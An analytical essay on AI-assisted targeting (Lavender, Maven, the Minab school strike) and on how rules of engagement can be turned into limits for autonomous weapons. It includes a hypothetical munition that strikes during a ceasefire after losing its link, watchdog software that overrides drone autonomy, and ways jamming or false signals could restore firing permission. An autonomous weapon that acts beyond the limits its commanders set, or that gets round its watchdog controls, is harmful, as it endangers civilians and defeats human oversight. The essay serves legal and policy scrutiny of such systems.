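The published limit of 20 civilian deaths does not by itself show whether officers judged the proportionality of each strike. If they did, and treated 20 as the point at which they had to ask a superior, the limit only moved authority down the chain of command. If they treated any strike on a junior militant within the limit as automatically permitted, they skipped the judgement that proportionality requires. The IDF says that its officers assess every strike individually, but one of +972's sources said that in practice the principle of proportionality did not exist.

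Ynet reported that the order expanding officers' authority went out at 1 p.m. on 7 October, the day of the Hamas attack and about two weeks before the reported decision to adopt Lavender's lists. The looser limit therefore did not depend on the decision to adopt the lists, but it made them far more usable. B. said that when the limit fell to five, staff found it hard to attack because they could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home.

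Too little time is the third explanation, and simple arithmetic can test it. The average time available for each target is:

time per target = reviewers × minutes each works ÷ nominations

As an illustration, suppose 100 reviewers split a list of 37,000 names. If each works eight hours a day for 30 days, they can spend about 39 minutes on each name. If they have only seven days, they can spend about nine minutes. At 20 seconds a name, they would finish the list in about two hours.

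These figures are generous, because real reviewers have other work and a check on where someone is living goes out of date quickly. But B.'s account supports the same conclusion. He said he checked dozens of targets a day. Sixty checks of 20 seconds take 20 minutes, which leaves most of a shift for other tasks. The length of the check seems to have depended on what the army asked for, not on the number of names.

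Superiors imposed the pressure that the officers described. B. recalled them shouting, "Bring us more targets." His colleagues lowered the threshold because they were running out of targets, whereas a staff overwhelmed by nominations would be expected to raise it. Another officer told +972 that in war there is no time to investigate every target and that a junior militant did not justify the effort, which is a decision about how to use staff time.

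The testimony suggests that the main factor was looser rules, and that demands for more targets led staff to use them to the full. If that is right, training reviewers to be more sceptical of software would have changed little, because nobody required them to look for its mistakes. This fits Amoroso and colleagues' view that the officers followed procedure and that the procedure broke IHL. Nobody can count the breaches reliably, partly because the military often failed to review civilian harm after strikes, according to The Jerusalem Post's report on the same investigation.

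### Maven and the pace of strikes on Iran

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reported for CNN that US forces had used AI more than in any earlier conflict. In March, a Pentagon official demonstrated how Palantir's Maven Smart System, the targeting software that the Air Force had tested at Nellis, identifies potential targets and passes them into a workflow for military leaders, replacing eight or nine separate systems. Several sources familiar with the operations said that AI tools such as Anthropic's language model Claude also sifted intelligence and flagged potential targets. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, told senators that humans make the decisions and that AI does not make lethal ones.

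General Michael Kurilla, who ran the 2025 bombing campaign against Iran, said that US Central Command had built a system that let it deal with more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, and that his successor was using it in 2026. His claim about the system's capacity does not show how many strikes a day began with a nomination from Maven, how many nominations staff rejected, or how long they spent on each.

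A thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision, according to an essay in the online journal War on the Rocks. That figure assumes that a single person or team makes every decision, one after another, around the clock. If 20 teams worked in parallel, each would have almost 29 minutes per strike, or less if they also had to examine nominations they rejected.

The 86-second figure is more realistic for a decision that the ROE reserve for one senior commander. Adding analysts improves his files without giving him more time to read them. If he personally approved a thousand strikes in a 16-hour day, he would have under a minute for each. A force that wants both a high pace and senior approval has to delegate the approval, group the targets, or let the commander sign files he has not read.

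An older figure comes closer to measuring individual work. The Conversation's *Gaza war* cites a 2024 Bloomberg report that an operator using Maven could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour, up from 30 without it. That cuts the time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Signing off meant agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions, which is only one step towards a strike. Other people may have checked the target later, but they may also have taken the sign-off as proof that someone had already looked closely.

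### What overloaded officers may do

Hill and Gerras, who teach at the US Army War College and write in a personal capacity, argue in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* that sensors, drones and networks will require decisions faster than people can make them, and predict that officers will improvise. They expect some officers to bundle many small approvals into a large one. They expect others to defer to the machine without the scrutiny that procedure demands, or to change its settings without permission so that fewer decisions reach them.

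Bundling targets would change the human role without any change in the rules. Suppose a program nominates 40 suspected launch sites in a valley and an officer approves them all with one signature. He is formally in the loop for every attack, but since each site will be attacked unless he happens to notice a reason to remove it, he is in practice on the loop.

This is a prediction about a future high-intensity war, and Hill and Gerras offer no measurements to support it. They quote Lavender's users to illustrate endless targets and deference. But in the cases +972 reported, staff lowered the threshold to get more targets, not to clear a backlog. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

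Hill and Gerras think giving up is alien to military culture, so they expect people to improvise instead. Some overloaded operators in the MIT drone experiment gave up on drones, but the experiment did not let them approve several strikes at once, so it did not test whether they would.

Hill and Gerras conclude that the armed forces will probably have to let machines make some lethal decisions. Their argument is strongest when an enemy's missiles and drones determine how fast forces must act. When most targets are buildings or people at home, it is simpler for commanders to nominate fewer targets.

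Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, points out in *The Triage Trap* that more time for review would not help a commander weigh options that a program has already filtered out. It might show him one building but leave out another plausible target or the option of waiting. Talbert wants doctrine to specify when a program must show alternatives and uncertainty. He also suggests hiding its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgement, making it as easy to question a target as to approve one, and requiring a one-sentence reason for each strike. If each reason took 20 seconds to write, a thousand strikes would require less than six hours of extra staff time. Talbert admits that people under pressure may turn such steps into a ritual.

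### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives a toll of at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, but Lyngaas, citing Iranian state media, gives a toll of at least 168 children. Neither report gives an American figure.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. According to Military Times, Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that the building had once been inside the base's perimeter and was walled off at some point between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media.

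US military investigators said American forces had probably carried out the strike on the school. As of mid-September 2026, the Pentagon had not released their findings. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. Lyngaas reported in May that it was not yet clear whether AI had played any part.

The site's history suggests a possible cause that does not involve AI. If the whole compound was entered in a target database before the wall went up, and nobody updated the entry, planners could have selected the school by hand. A program that used the same database could have repeated the mistake, ranked the building highly and made the entry look recently verified. A program could also have misread a recent image. No published evidence favours any of these explanations.

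To establish AI's role, investigators would need to know from the target file's history who or what first nominated the building, the date of the images behind the nomination, what changed when Maven or another program handled the file, and what the approving commander saw. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told CNN that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. A commander who reasonably believed he was attacking a naval building made a terrible mistake but may not have broken his ROE. Investigators could reach a different finding about the staff who maintained the database.

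Lack of time is a weak excuse for misidentifying a building that had stood there for years, because the United States and Israel chose when to attack. Planners could have checked fixed targets beforehand, unless someone nominated the school only at the last minute. Software could have helped them. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told a congressional commission that AI can detect changes in imagery and help verify intelligence. The War on the Rocks essay proposes a second AI that would challenge each nomination. At Minab, a second program would have been useful only if it had checked a source other than the possibly outdated file, such as a recent image of the wall or the school's website.

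### Oversight of civilian harm

The Pentagon had fewer means of investigating such strikes than two years earlier. In 2022 it adopted a plan for preventing, tracking and responding to civilian harm, which included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to centralize expertise. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (13 May 2026) examined how well the department had carried out the plan.

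According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the inspector general found that the programme made progress until 2025, when senior officials proposed major changes to it. Hegseth announced no decision on the proposals, but officials shut down parts of the programme. Military Times lists the main problems: staff left or moved to other jobs, funding ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm, and a senior steering committee stopped meeting. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence (2026) reports that it had about 40 staff in January 2025 and then lost roughly two thirds of them.

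Federal law requires the Pentagon to operate the centre. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* quotes Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, telling the Army's leaders that they were breaking the law. It also reports that the Pentagon had sent Congress a proposal to repeal the requirement in May 2025. The legal analysis in Just Security concludes that the report reveals violations of federal law and the department's policy.

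Critics have also called the report too lenient. A former head of harm assessments at the centre said it was a "whitewash" that played down the damage, according to The Intercept (2026). Just Security notes that the president had dismissed the previous inspector general and that the new one's earlier ties to the administration had raised doubts about the office's independence. Such ties would give the office a reason to soften its criticism, which makes its adverse findings more credible. In August, Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reported that the Pentagon might partly restore the programme.

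The findings help explain why outsiders know so little about the accuracy of AI-assisted targeting. The Intercept reported that the commander of the Iran campaign said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, although the defunded database could have served that purpose. The findings do not show that the cuts caused the strike on Minab or any other breach.

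Better records of harm would still not show what part the software played in it. The law requires the Pentagon to send Congress an annual report on civilian casualties, but not to state whether AI contributed to an incident. At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed adding that requirement. The information would be most useful if the Pentagon also recorded AI's role in strikes that went as planned. If AI had a part in 60 per cent of harmful strikes, that would look alarming, but if it had a part in 90 per cent of all strikes, harmful strikes would have involved AI less often than strikes in general.

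### More lawful targets and less restraint

Software could greatly increase destruction even if it never made a mistake and every reviewer obeyed the rules. Shereshevsky and Shany base their argument about restraint on the structure of IHL, which forbids some attacks and permits others but never requires a force to attack every lawful target. When software finds more lawful targets, a force's conduct moves closer to the most that the law allows. Shereshevsky thinks the danger is greatest where the two sides hate each other, because moral and practical reasons for holding back are weakest there.

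The argument is theoretical, but the figures that +972 collected for Israel's campaigns in Gaza allow a rough comparison.

| Campaign | Days | Targets attacked | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Intelligence sources told +972 that the air force had run out of worthwhile targets after about three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021, but still had targets after nearly two months in 2023. This fits the idea that a shortage of targets used to limit bombing. But the IDF first used the Gospel in 2021, when the daily rate of bombing was lower than in 2012, so the software alone did not raise the pace. By 2023 Israel had also decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a target in his home, whatever his rank,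 which would have lengthened the target list however people were found. Other shortages still mattered, since one officer said the army stopped bombing junior militants mainly to save munitions.

One of Shereshevsky and Shany's proposals is to allow software-assisted strikes only against high-value targets, instead of setting the fixed limit on civilian harm described earlier. States would have to agree on what makes a target valuable. Stricter limits could also encourage an enemy to place more fighters among civilians.

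A government can write restraint into its ROE without waiting for new law. A US general told a defence magazine that during the campaign against Islamic State, the cut-off value for civilian casualties was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander, and a strike that risked 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of Central Command. Under British doctrine, according to the War on the Rocks essay, a lawyer considers whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should, given the effect on allies, local people or peace talks. Software can speed up parts of the legal check, but the policy adviser has no fixed rule that software could apply, and staff under pressure to strike a thousand targets a day may stop considering whether they should strike each one.

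Shereshevsky leaves open whether an army without such software would have destroyed much less in a war as bitter as the one in Gaza. Israel said it had bombed 2,687 targets in the first five days, before the reported decision to adopt Lavender's lists. About half were what the army reportedly calls "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings in the middle of cities, which planners could have found on a map.

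## Autonomous weapons under rules of engagement

An autonomous weapon attacks without anyone having approved, or even seen, the particular target, whereas an officer who spent 20 seconds on a name from Lavender could still refuse to approve the strike. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) adopts the definition in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including weapons with a human on the loop, such as Patriot in automatic mode.

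People still decide to use autonomous weapons, but they decide earlier and usually approve a class of targets in an area, because they don't yet know which object the weapon will attack. Soldiers normally interpret ROE on the spot, but for an autonomous weapon someone has to translate the ROE beforehand into limits that software can check, such as the type of target, the area, the duration, the number of attacks and the conditions for aborting.

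### Turning orders into limits

A limit works only if the weapon can measure whatever the limit restricts. Software can compare the weapon's position with a boundary, its clock with a time window, and its record of attacks with a maximum. These limits don't make the weapon any better at recognising targets, but they give it fewer chances to be wrong. Suppose a program mistakes one harmless vehicle in 1,000 for a missile launcher. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake among n harmless vehicles is:

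P = 1 − (1 − 0.001)^n

A munition that examines 2,000 harmless vehicles has about an 86 per cent chance of making at least one mistake. If it searches a tenth of the area and examines 200, the chance falls to about 18 per cent. Real errors tend to cluster, because a program that misidentifies a local make of lorry once will probably do so again. A force would therefore also need to test the program on the vehicles it is likely to meet.

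Governments that discuss these weapons at the UN have proposed similar limits. Their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) has worked on a draft, the *Rolling text* (2025). The December 2025 version would have states restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. Under the draft, states should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can disable itself.

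| Term in the ROE | Possible limit | What the limit can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Coordinates | An error in the weapon's own position |
| Time window | Start and end times | A change in the situation before the end |
| Number of attacks | A maximum | Attacks by other weapons, if links are down |
| Type of target | A classifier's label | Decoys, look-alikes, objects no longer in military use |
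| Protected sites | A list with safety distances | Sites missing from the list |
| Hostile intent | Signs such as an aimed weapon | The reason for the behaviour |
| Proportionality | A ceiling on expected civilian casualties | The military value of the attack |
| Surrender | Signals such as raised hands | Other signals, and people the sensors can't see |

Even simple limits require planning. If a commander launches five munitions and allows two attacks in total, each munition has to signal the others when it attacks. If they can't communicate, all five might attack, so to be safe the commander would have to authorize two of them before launch to make one attack each and use the other three only for observation.

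Hostile intent is much harder to write as a limit, because it depends on what someone is about to do. A program can measure some of the signs, but the Sanremo handbook warns that no checklist of them is conclusive. A soldier in doubt can shout a warning and watch what happens, while a small munition may have no way to warn anyone. Commanders can avoid most of this difficulty by using autonomous weapons only where the ROE permit force because of a target's status. A declared enemy's radar is a relatively easy case, since the program has to recognise an object rather than interpret behaviour. But status can change too, as at Minab, where the school apparently stood on a site that had once been part of a naval base.

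For proportionality, a commander could set a ceiling of zero on expected civilian harm and have the weapon abort if it detects any civilian nearby. That ceiling is usually stricter than IHL requires, and it largely removes the need to weigh civilian lives against the value of the attack. A higher ceiling still requires that weighing, because the value of an attack varies. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire at a crowded base may justify a risk to civilians that would be excessive once the launcher has run out of missiles. Somebody would therefore have to update the ceiling when the value of the attack changes.

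Soldiers can surrender in many ways. Athena AI, the program in the Australian pilot, could recognise raised hands, but a soldier might instead wave a shirt or drop his rifle, or he might be too badly wounded to signal at all. A camera can't see that the crew inside a vehicle want to give up. The problem is most serious for weapons that attack people and hardly arises for an attack on an unattended radar.

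### A munition that loses its link

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. In a hypothetical case, a commander sends one to attack the missile launchers of a declared enemy force. It may attack only inside a square ten kilometres on each side, between 14:00 and 14:40, and no closer than 500 metres to a hospital. An operator watches the video and can stop an attack.

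At 14:10 the link fails. Nobody can now stop the munition, so it follows the setting the commander chose before launch. He could have set it to hold fire without a link or to continue within its limits. Suppose he set it to continue, because he expected jamming and the launchers threatened his troops.

At 14:12 satellite navigation fails too, and the munition has to estimate its position from its own sensors. Suppose the possible error is ten metres at first and grows by 50 metres a minute. By 14:24 it is 610 metres. To be sure of attacking only inside the square, the munition must stay 610 metres from every edge. This leaves a square with sides of 8.78 kilometres and reduces the permitted area from 100 to about 77 square kilometres. The safety distance around the hospital grows from 500 to 1,110 metres. The commander's order hasn't changed, but a munition that did not allow for this error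 could break the order while its software showed no violation.

Meanwhile, headquarters has agreed to a local ceasefire from 14:20. At 14:25 the munition detects and correctly identifies a launcher well inside the smaller square and far from the hospital. An attack would comply with every limit in the software but breach the ROE now in force. The MIT drone operators faced a similar problem with cancelled targets, but unlike the munition, they could receive the message.

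The commander could have prevented this breach by having the munition set to stop attacking after five minutes without a link. But if there had been no ceasefire, that setting would have left intact a launcher that might then have fired on his troops, and the enemy could have stopped the munition's attacks by jamming the link. He has to weigh these risks before launch, without knowing which will arise.

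### When permissions should return

Weapons also need a rule for what happens when a lost signal returns. Burak Oktenli, in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that a weapon's permissions should contract immediately when its evidence degrades and be restored only deliberately. If the software restores permissions as readily as it withdraws them, a single clean position update could restore full permission to attack. An adversary could then influence when the weapon can fire by briefly pausing its jamming. Permission might also switch rapidly on and off as a signal hovers around the threshold. Thermostats avoid this problem by turning the heating off at a higher temperature than they turn it on.

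Oktenli wants designers to state, before anyone uses the weapon, what evidence it needs for each kind of action. After a failure, the weapon would have to collect good evidence for some time, confirm it from an independent source, prompt the operator again, or some combination of these. If the target track or the software version changes before the attack, the earlier permission should lapse. He would vary the recovery rule by weapon, because a short-range defence against a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition near civilians.

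Suppose the link in the example returns for two seconds at 14:30. If any contact restores permission, the munition can attack again, even though two seconds may be too short to transmit news of the ceasefire. If the munition requires new approval from the operator, who knows about the ceasefire, it will hold fire.

Requiring evidence to persist helps most against brief or random errors. A disrupted sensor with a 20 per cent chance of giving a misleadingly good reading would give five in a row about three times in 10,000, if the readings are independent. But an adversary might keep up a convincing false signal for as long as the rule requires, so an independent source or a human check offers better protection against deception than a longer wait.

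One objection is that an enemy who knew about these rules would jam constantly and create a sanctuary. Oktenli replies that leaving permissions unchanged would not defeat the jamming and would only let the weapon attack despite the uncertainty. He suggests that a weapon which may no longer attack could still navigate, follow a target or return to a chosen area. It could also keep permission to attack certain targets that several of its own sensors can confirm. These measures make jamming less effective, but an enemy that hides its launchers among lorries will still gain some protection, and a commander who finds that unacceptable will want a looser rule.

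Directive 3000.09 already requires something similar. According to Oktenli, a weapon under the directive should end an engagement or get further input from an operator if it can't complete the engagement within its limits of time, area and other operating conditions. He adds that US test procedures cover electronic attack and degraded states, but do not explicitly require testers to record how a weapon's permissions change over time. Without that record, a test might show that jamming stopped an attack but not that the weapon regained permission too soon.

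### The watchdog flights at Eglin

In July 2023, US Air Force engineers at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida tested a limit on where an autonomous drone could fly. Sandboxx's *Complete the mission or follow the rules?* reports that the engineers gave the drone, a small Osprey MK III, a flight path that would take it outside its permitted airspace, then handed control to its onboard autonomy once it was in the air. Whenever the drone came close to the boundary, a watchdog program disengaged the autonomy and sent the drone to a preset point. The drone made five flights over three days, totaling 2.7 hours.

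The watchdog sits between the autonomy software and the aircraft, and it overrode a command that would have crossed the boundary. The drone didn't weigh its mission against the rules, although the article describes the override as the AI making the right decision. Keeping the watchdog separate is useful because engineers can test a short program with one task much more thoroughly than the complicated software it restrains. They can also replace the autonomy software without rewriting the boundary.

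Five short flights provide little evidence of reliability. Even if the drone had approached the boundary 30 times without a failure, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10 per cent (at the 95 per cent confidence level). The account also doesn't mention any interference with navigation. A watchdog that received a false position would enforce the boundary in the wrong place.

The flights tested compliance with a geographic boundary, which is the easiest kind of limit to program. They involved no decision about whether an object was a lawful target or whether civilian harm would be excessive. A drone could stay inside its airspace and still attack a school. Engineers could add similar watchdogs for time limits, the number of attacks and a list of protected sites. But a watchdog for distinction would need its own way of recognising civilians, and it could make the same mistakes as the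 classifier it was supposed to check.

Units might also switch off a watchdog that interferes too often. Some F-16 pilots turned off a system that automatically pulled their aircraft up to avoid hitting the ground, because it sometimes reacted to obstacles that weren't there. Pilots came to accept the system as engineers improved it and they got used to it. A watchdog that blocked many lawful attacks would probably meet the same resistance, so a force would need to control who can disable it or change its settings.

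### Approval before launch

Devitt proposes that commanders approve an autonomous weapon's actions in an "advance control directive". She takes the idea from medicine, where patients can record which treatments they want in case they later become unable to decide. A commander would decide in advance, with expert advice and without the pressure of an attack, what a weapon may do once events move too fast for a person to follow. Devitt sees the same need in very slow missions, where a person can't stay attentive, and with large groups of machines that act at once.

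Commanders would first need to learn how the system behaves. Devitt suggests simulations that slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones, so that people can examine the machine's choices at a human pace. Investigators could also compare the weapon's actions with a written directive. This addresses a problem in the cases from Gaza and Kuwait, where it was hard to tell whether an error came from the people who used a system or from those who set its criteria.

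The main objection is that circumstances change after launch, as they did in the ceasefire example. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. A commander who has lost contact with the weapon can't do that, however carefully he wrote the directive.

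The medical comparison has the same weakness. A doctor or relative can interpret a patient's instructions if something unexpected happens, but a munition has no such interpreter on board. A patient also accepts risks to himself, while a commander's directive puts other people at risk.

How much this matters depends largely on how long the weapon operates. Suppose an event that would make the commander withdraw his approval happens once every ten hours on average. If such events occur at random, the chance of at least one is about 1 per cent in six minutes, 6 per cent in 40 minutes and 63 per cent in ten hours. Approval to fire artillery is considered meaningful even though crews can't recall a shell either. But a shell flies for a short time towards a place that somebody chose, while a loitering munition may search for much longer and select its own target.

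Devitt acknowledges that it is an open question whether these systems are predictable enough to meet ethical and legal concerns. On her account, people are morally responsible only if they could reasonably have foreseen the consequences of their decision. If testers have told a commander that a munition might confuse two kinds of lorry, he can foresee that mistake. But if software behaves in a way that nobody anticipated, the fact that he signed a directive doesn't mean he could reasonably have foreseen the result.

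### American policy

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgment when setting the limits and launching the weapon, provided the weapon has passed the required tests and legal reviews. The directive doesn't require anyone to approve each attack.

In June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. That period ended by the end of September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the revision. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon's definitions need updating because there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons"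 means.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document and found a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter envisages a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. It also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

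This chapter describes a possible future and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for following the law and the ROE. It acknowledges that unambiguous ethical guidelines are needed but doesn't supply them. Until those guidelines exist, a commander could be responsible for keeping an autonomous system within ROE that nobody has translated into limits for that system.

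The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* that Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) that the command was still only a proposal, with a target date of 1 October 2027. Its planners are to work on investment, rapid testing and purchasing. Vincent (2026) reported on 2 December in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that they had received near-term deadlines. If the purchasing requirements don't include ROE-based limits, units may have to add them to weapons that manufacturers have already finished.

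### A five-second rule

The policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wants Congress to require that a human have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack. Operational commanders could waive the rule, and it wouldn't apply to defensive systems that have to react immediately. ARI argues that without a few seconds to think, an operator can only rubber-stamp the machine's choice.

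An operator may be able to spot an obvious mistake in five seconds, but can rarely verify a target in that time. Even the 20-second checks on Lavender's names were too short for that. If 40 munitions each found a target at the same moment, one operator would have an eighth of a second per target, unless the law required the five-second periods to run one after another.

A statute would also have to set what the weapon does by default when the operator doesn't answer, because the rule requires a real human decision only if the weapon then holds fire. The same default would apply when a link fails, since the operator can't respond within the five seconds. A munition would have to hold fire unless the commander had waived the rule before launch. Commanders who expect jamming in every operation could make such waivers routine.

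ARI also proposes that manufacturers document a system's training data, known failures and suitable uses before they can win a contract. This might improve compliance with ROE more than the five seconds would. A program trained on images from one region can fail in another without warning, and an operator watching the same images may not notice. If the commander knows which vehicles the program tends to confuse, he can exclude them or keep the weapon out of areas where they are common.

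### Britain and the UN talks

*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), published by the charity Action on Armed Violence, raises similar worries about British plans for autonomous targeting. These worries concern human control, civilian casualties and the Ministry of Defence's failure to record civilian harm. Poor records would make it hard to tell whether a new system led to more wrongful attacks. As with the American data on civilian harm, the ministry would need to start recording before it introduced the system, to have a baseline for comparison.

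The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states, which make decisions by consensus. On 4 September 2026, its experts agreed on the basic elements for defining autonomous weapons and their use, according to Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026). The final wording may differ from the draft of December 2025. That draft prohibited weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law requires. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which does not require a human decision on every attack. Its limits on target type, area and duration were only recommendations, which states *should* apply.

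The convention's review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to spend two more years developing an instrument. The conference replaced the word "negotiate" with "develop" after some delegations objected to it, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The experts can still recommend a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, saying the path to one is "still open".

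Support for a treaty depends on what it would contain. In a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. But only 76 had said by September that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of these belong to the convention, a majority of its members but far from a consensus. Some observers and former military officials have suggested that states consider negotiating outside the convention. A treaty made that way could be stricter, but the main producers of these weapons might not join.

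The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restricts the rest. This would remove most of the cases in which a machine has to recognise surrender or hostile intent, but proportionality would remain a problem because civilians may be standing next to a military target such as a launcher.

### Whether to require a human decision

One argument for requiring a human decision is that people can respond to facts that nobody wrote into the limits. An operator who sees villagers dismantling a launcher for scrap would know that something was wrong even if his orders didn't mention it. Reliability matters too. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told the Pentagon that AI was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and the two fell out over this. Mistakes could also spread quickly, because every weapon with the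 same software may misread the same kind of vehicle, while different operators would probably make different mistakes.

The case against requiring human approval is strongest for missile defence, where everyone the system protects may die while it waits for a person to respond. Jamming can also cut a weapon's communications. ARI calls operations without communications the strongest case for autonomy, because a weapon that needs approval is useless when its link fails. But it adds that mistakes are also most dangerous then, since nobody can call the weapon back.

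Opponents can also point out that human decisions are often poor. Australian cadets frequently shot someone holding a camera, and the crew of the Vincennes believed a climbing airliner was diving. A munition has no crew to protect, so a commander can set it to hold fire in doubtful cases where a frightened soldier might shoot. This works only if the software can recognise a doubtful case. If it labels a camera as a rifle with high confidence, the instruction to hold fire will not apply.

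Much of the disagreement therefore concerns what the human would add. Douer and Meyer's model implies that an operator adds little to a machine that is much better than he is. He adds more if he has information the machine lacks, such as a report of a ceasefire or a second view of the target. A legal requirement would be more useful if it guaranteed him that information and made the weapon hold fire until he answered. Attackers who can wait could meet this requirement at a moderate disadvantage. A force under missile attack could not, and an army whose links are constantly jammed would have to give up some lawful attacks that an enemy without the same rule would carry out.
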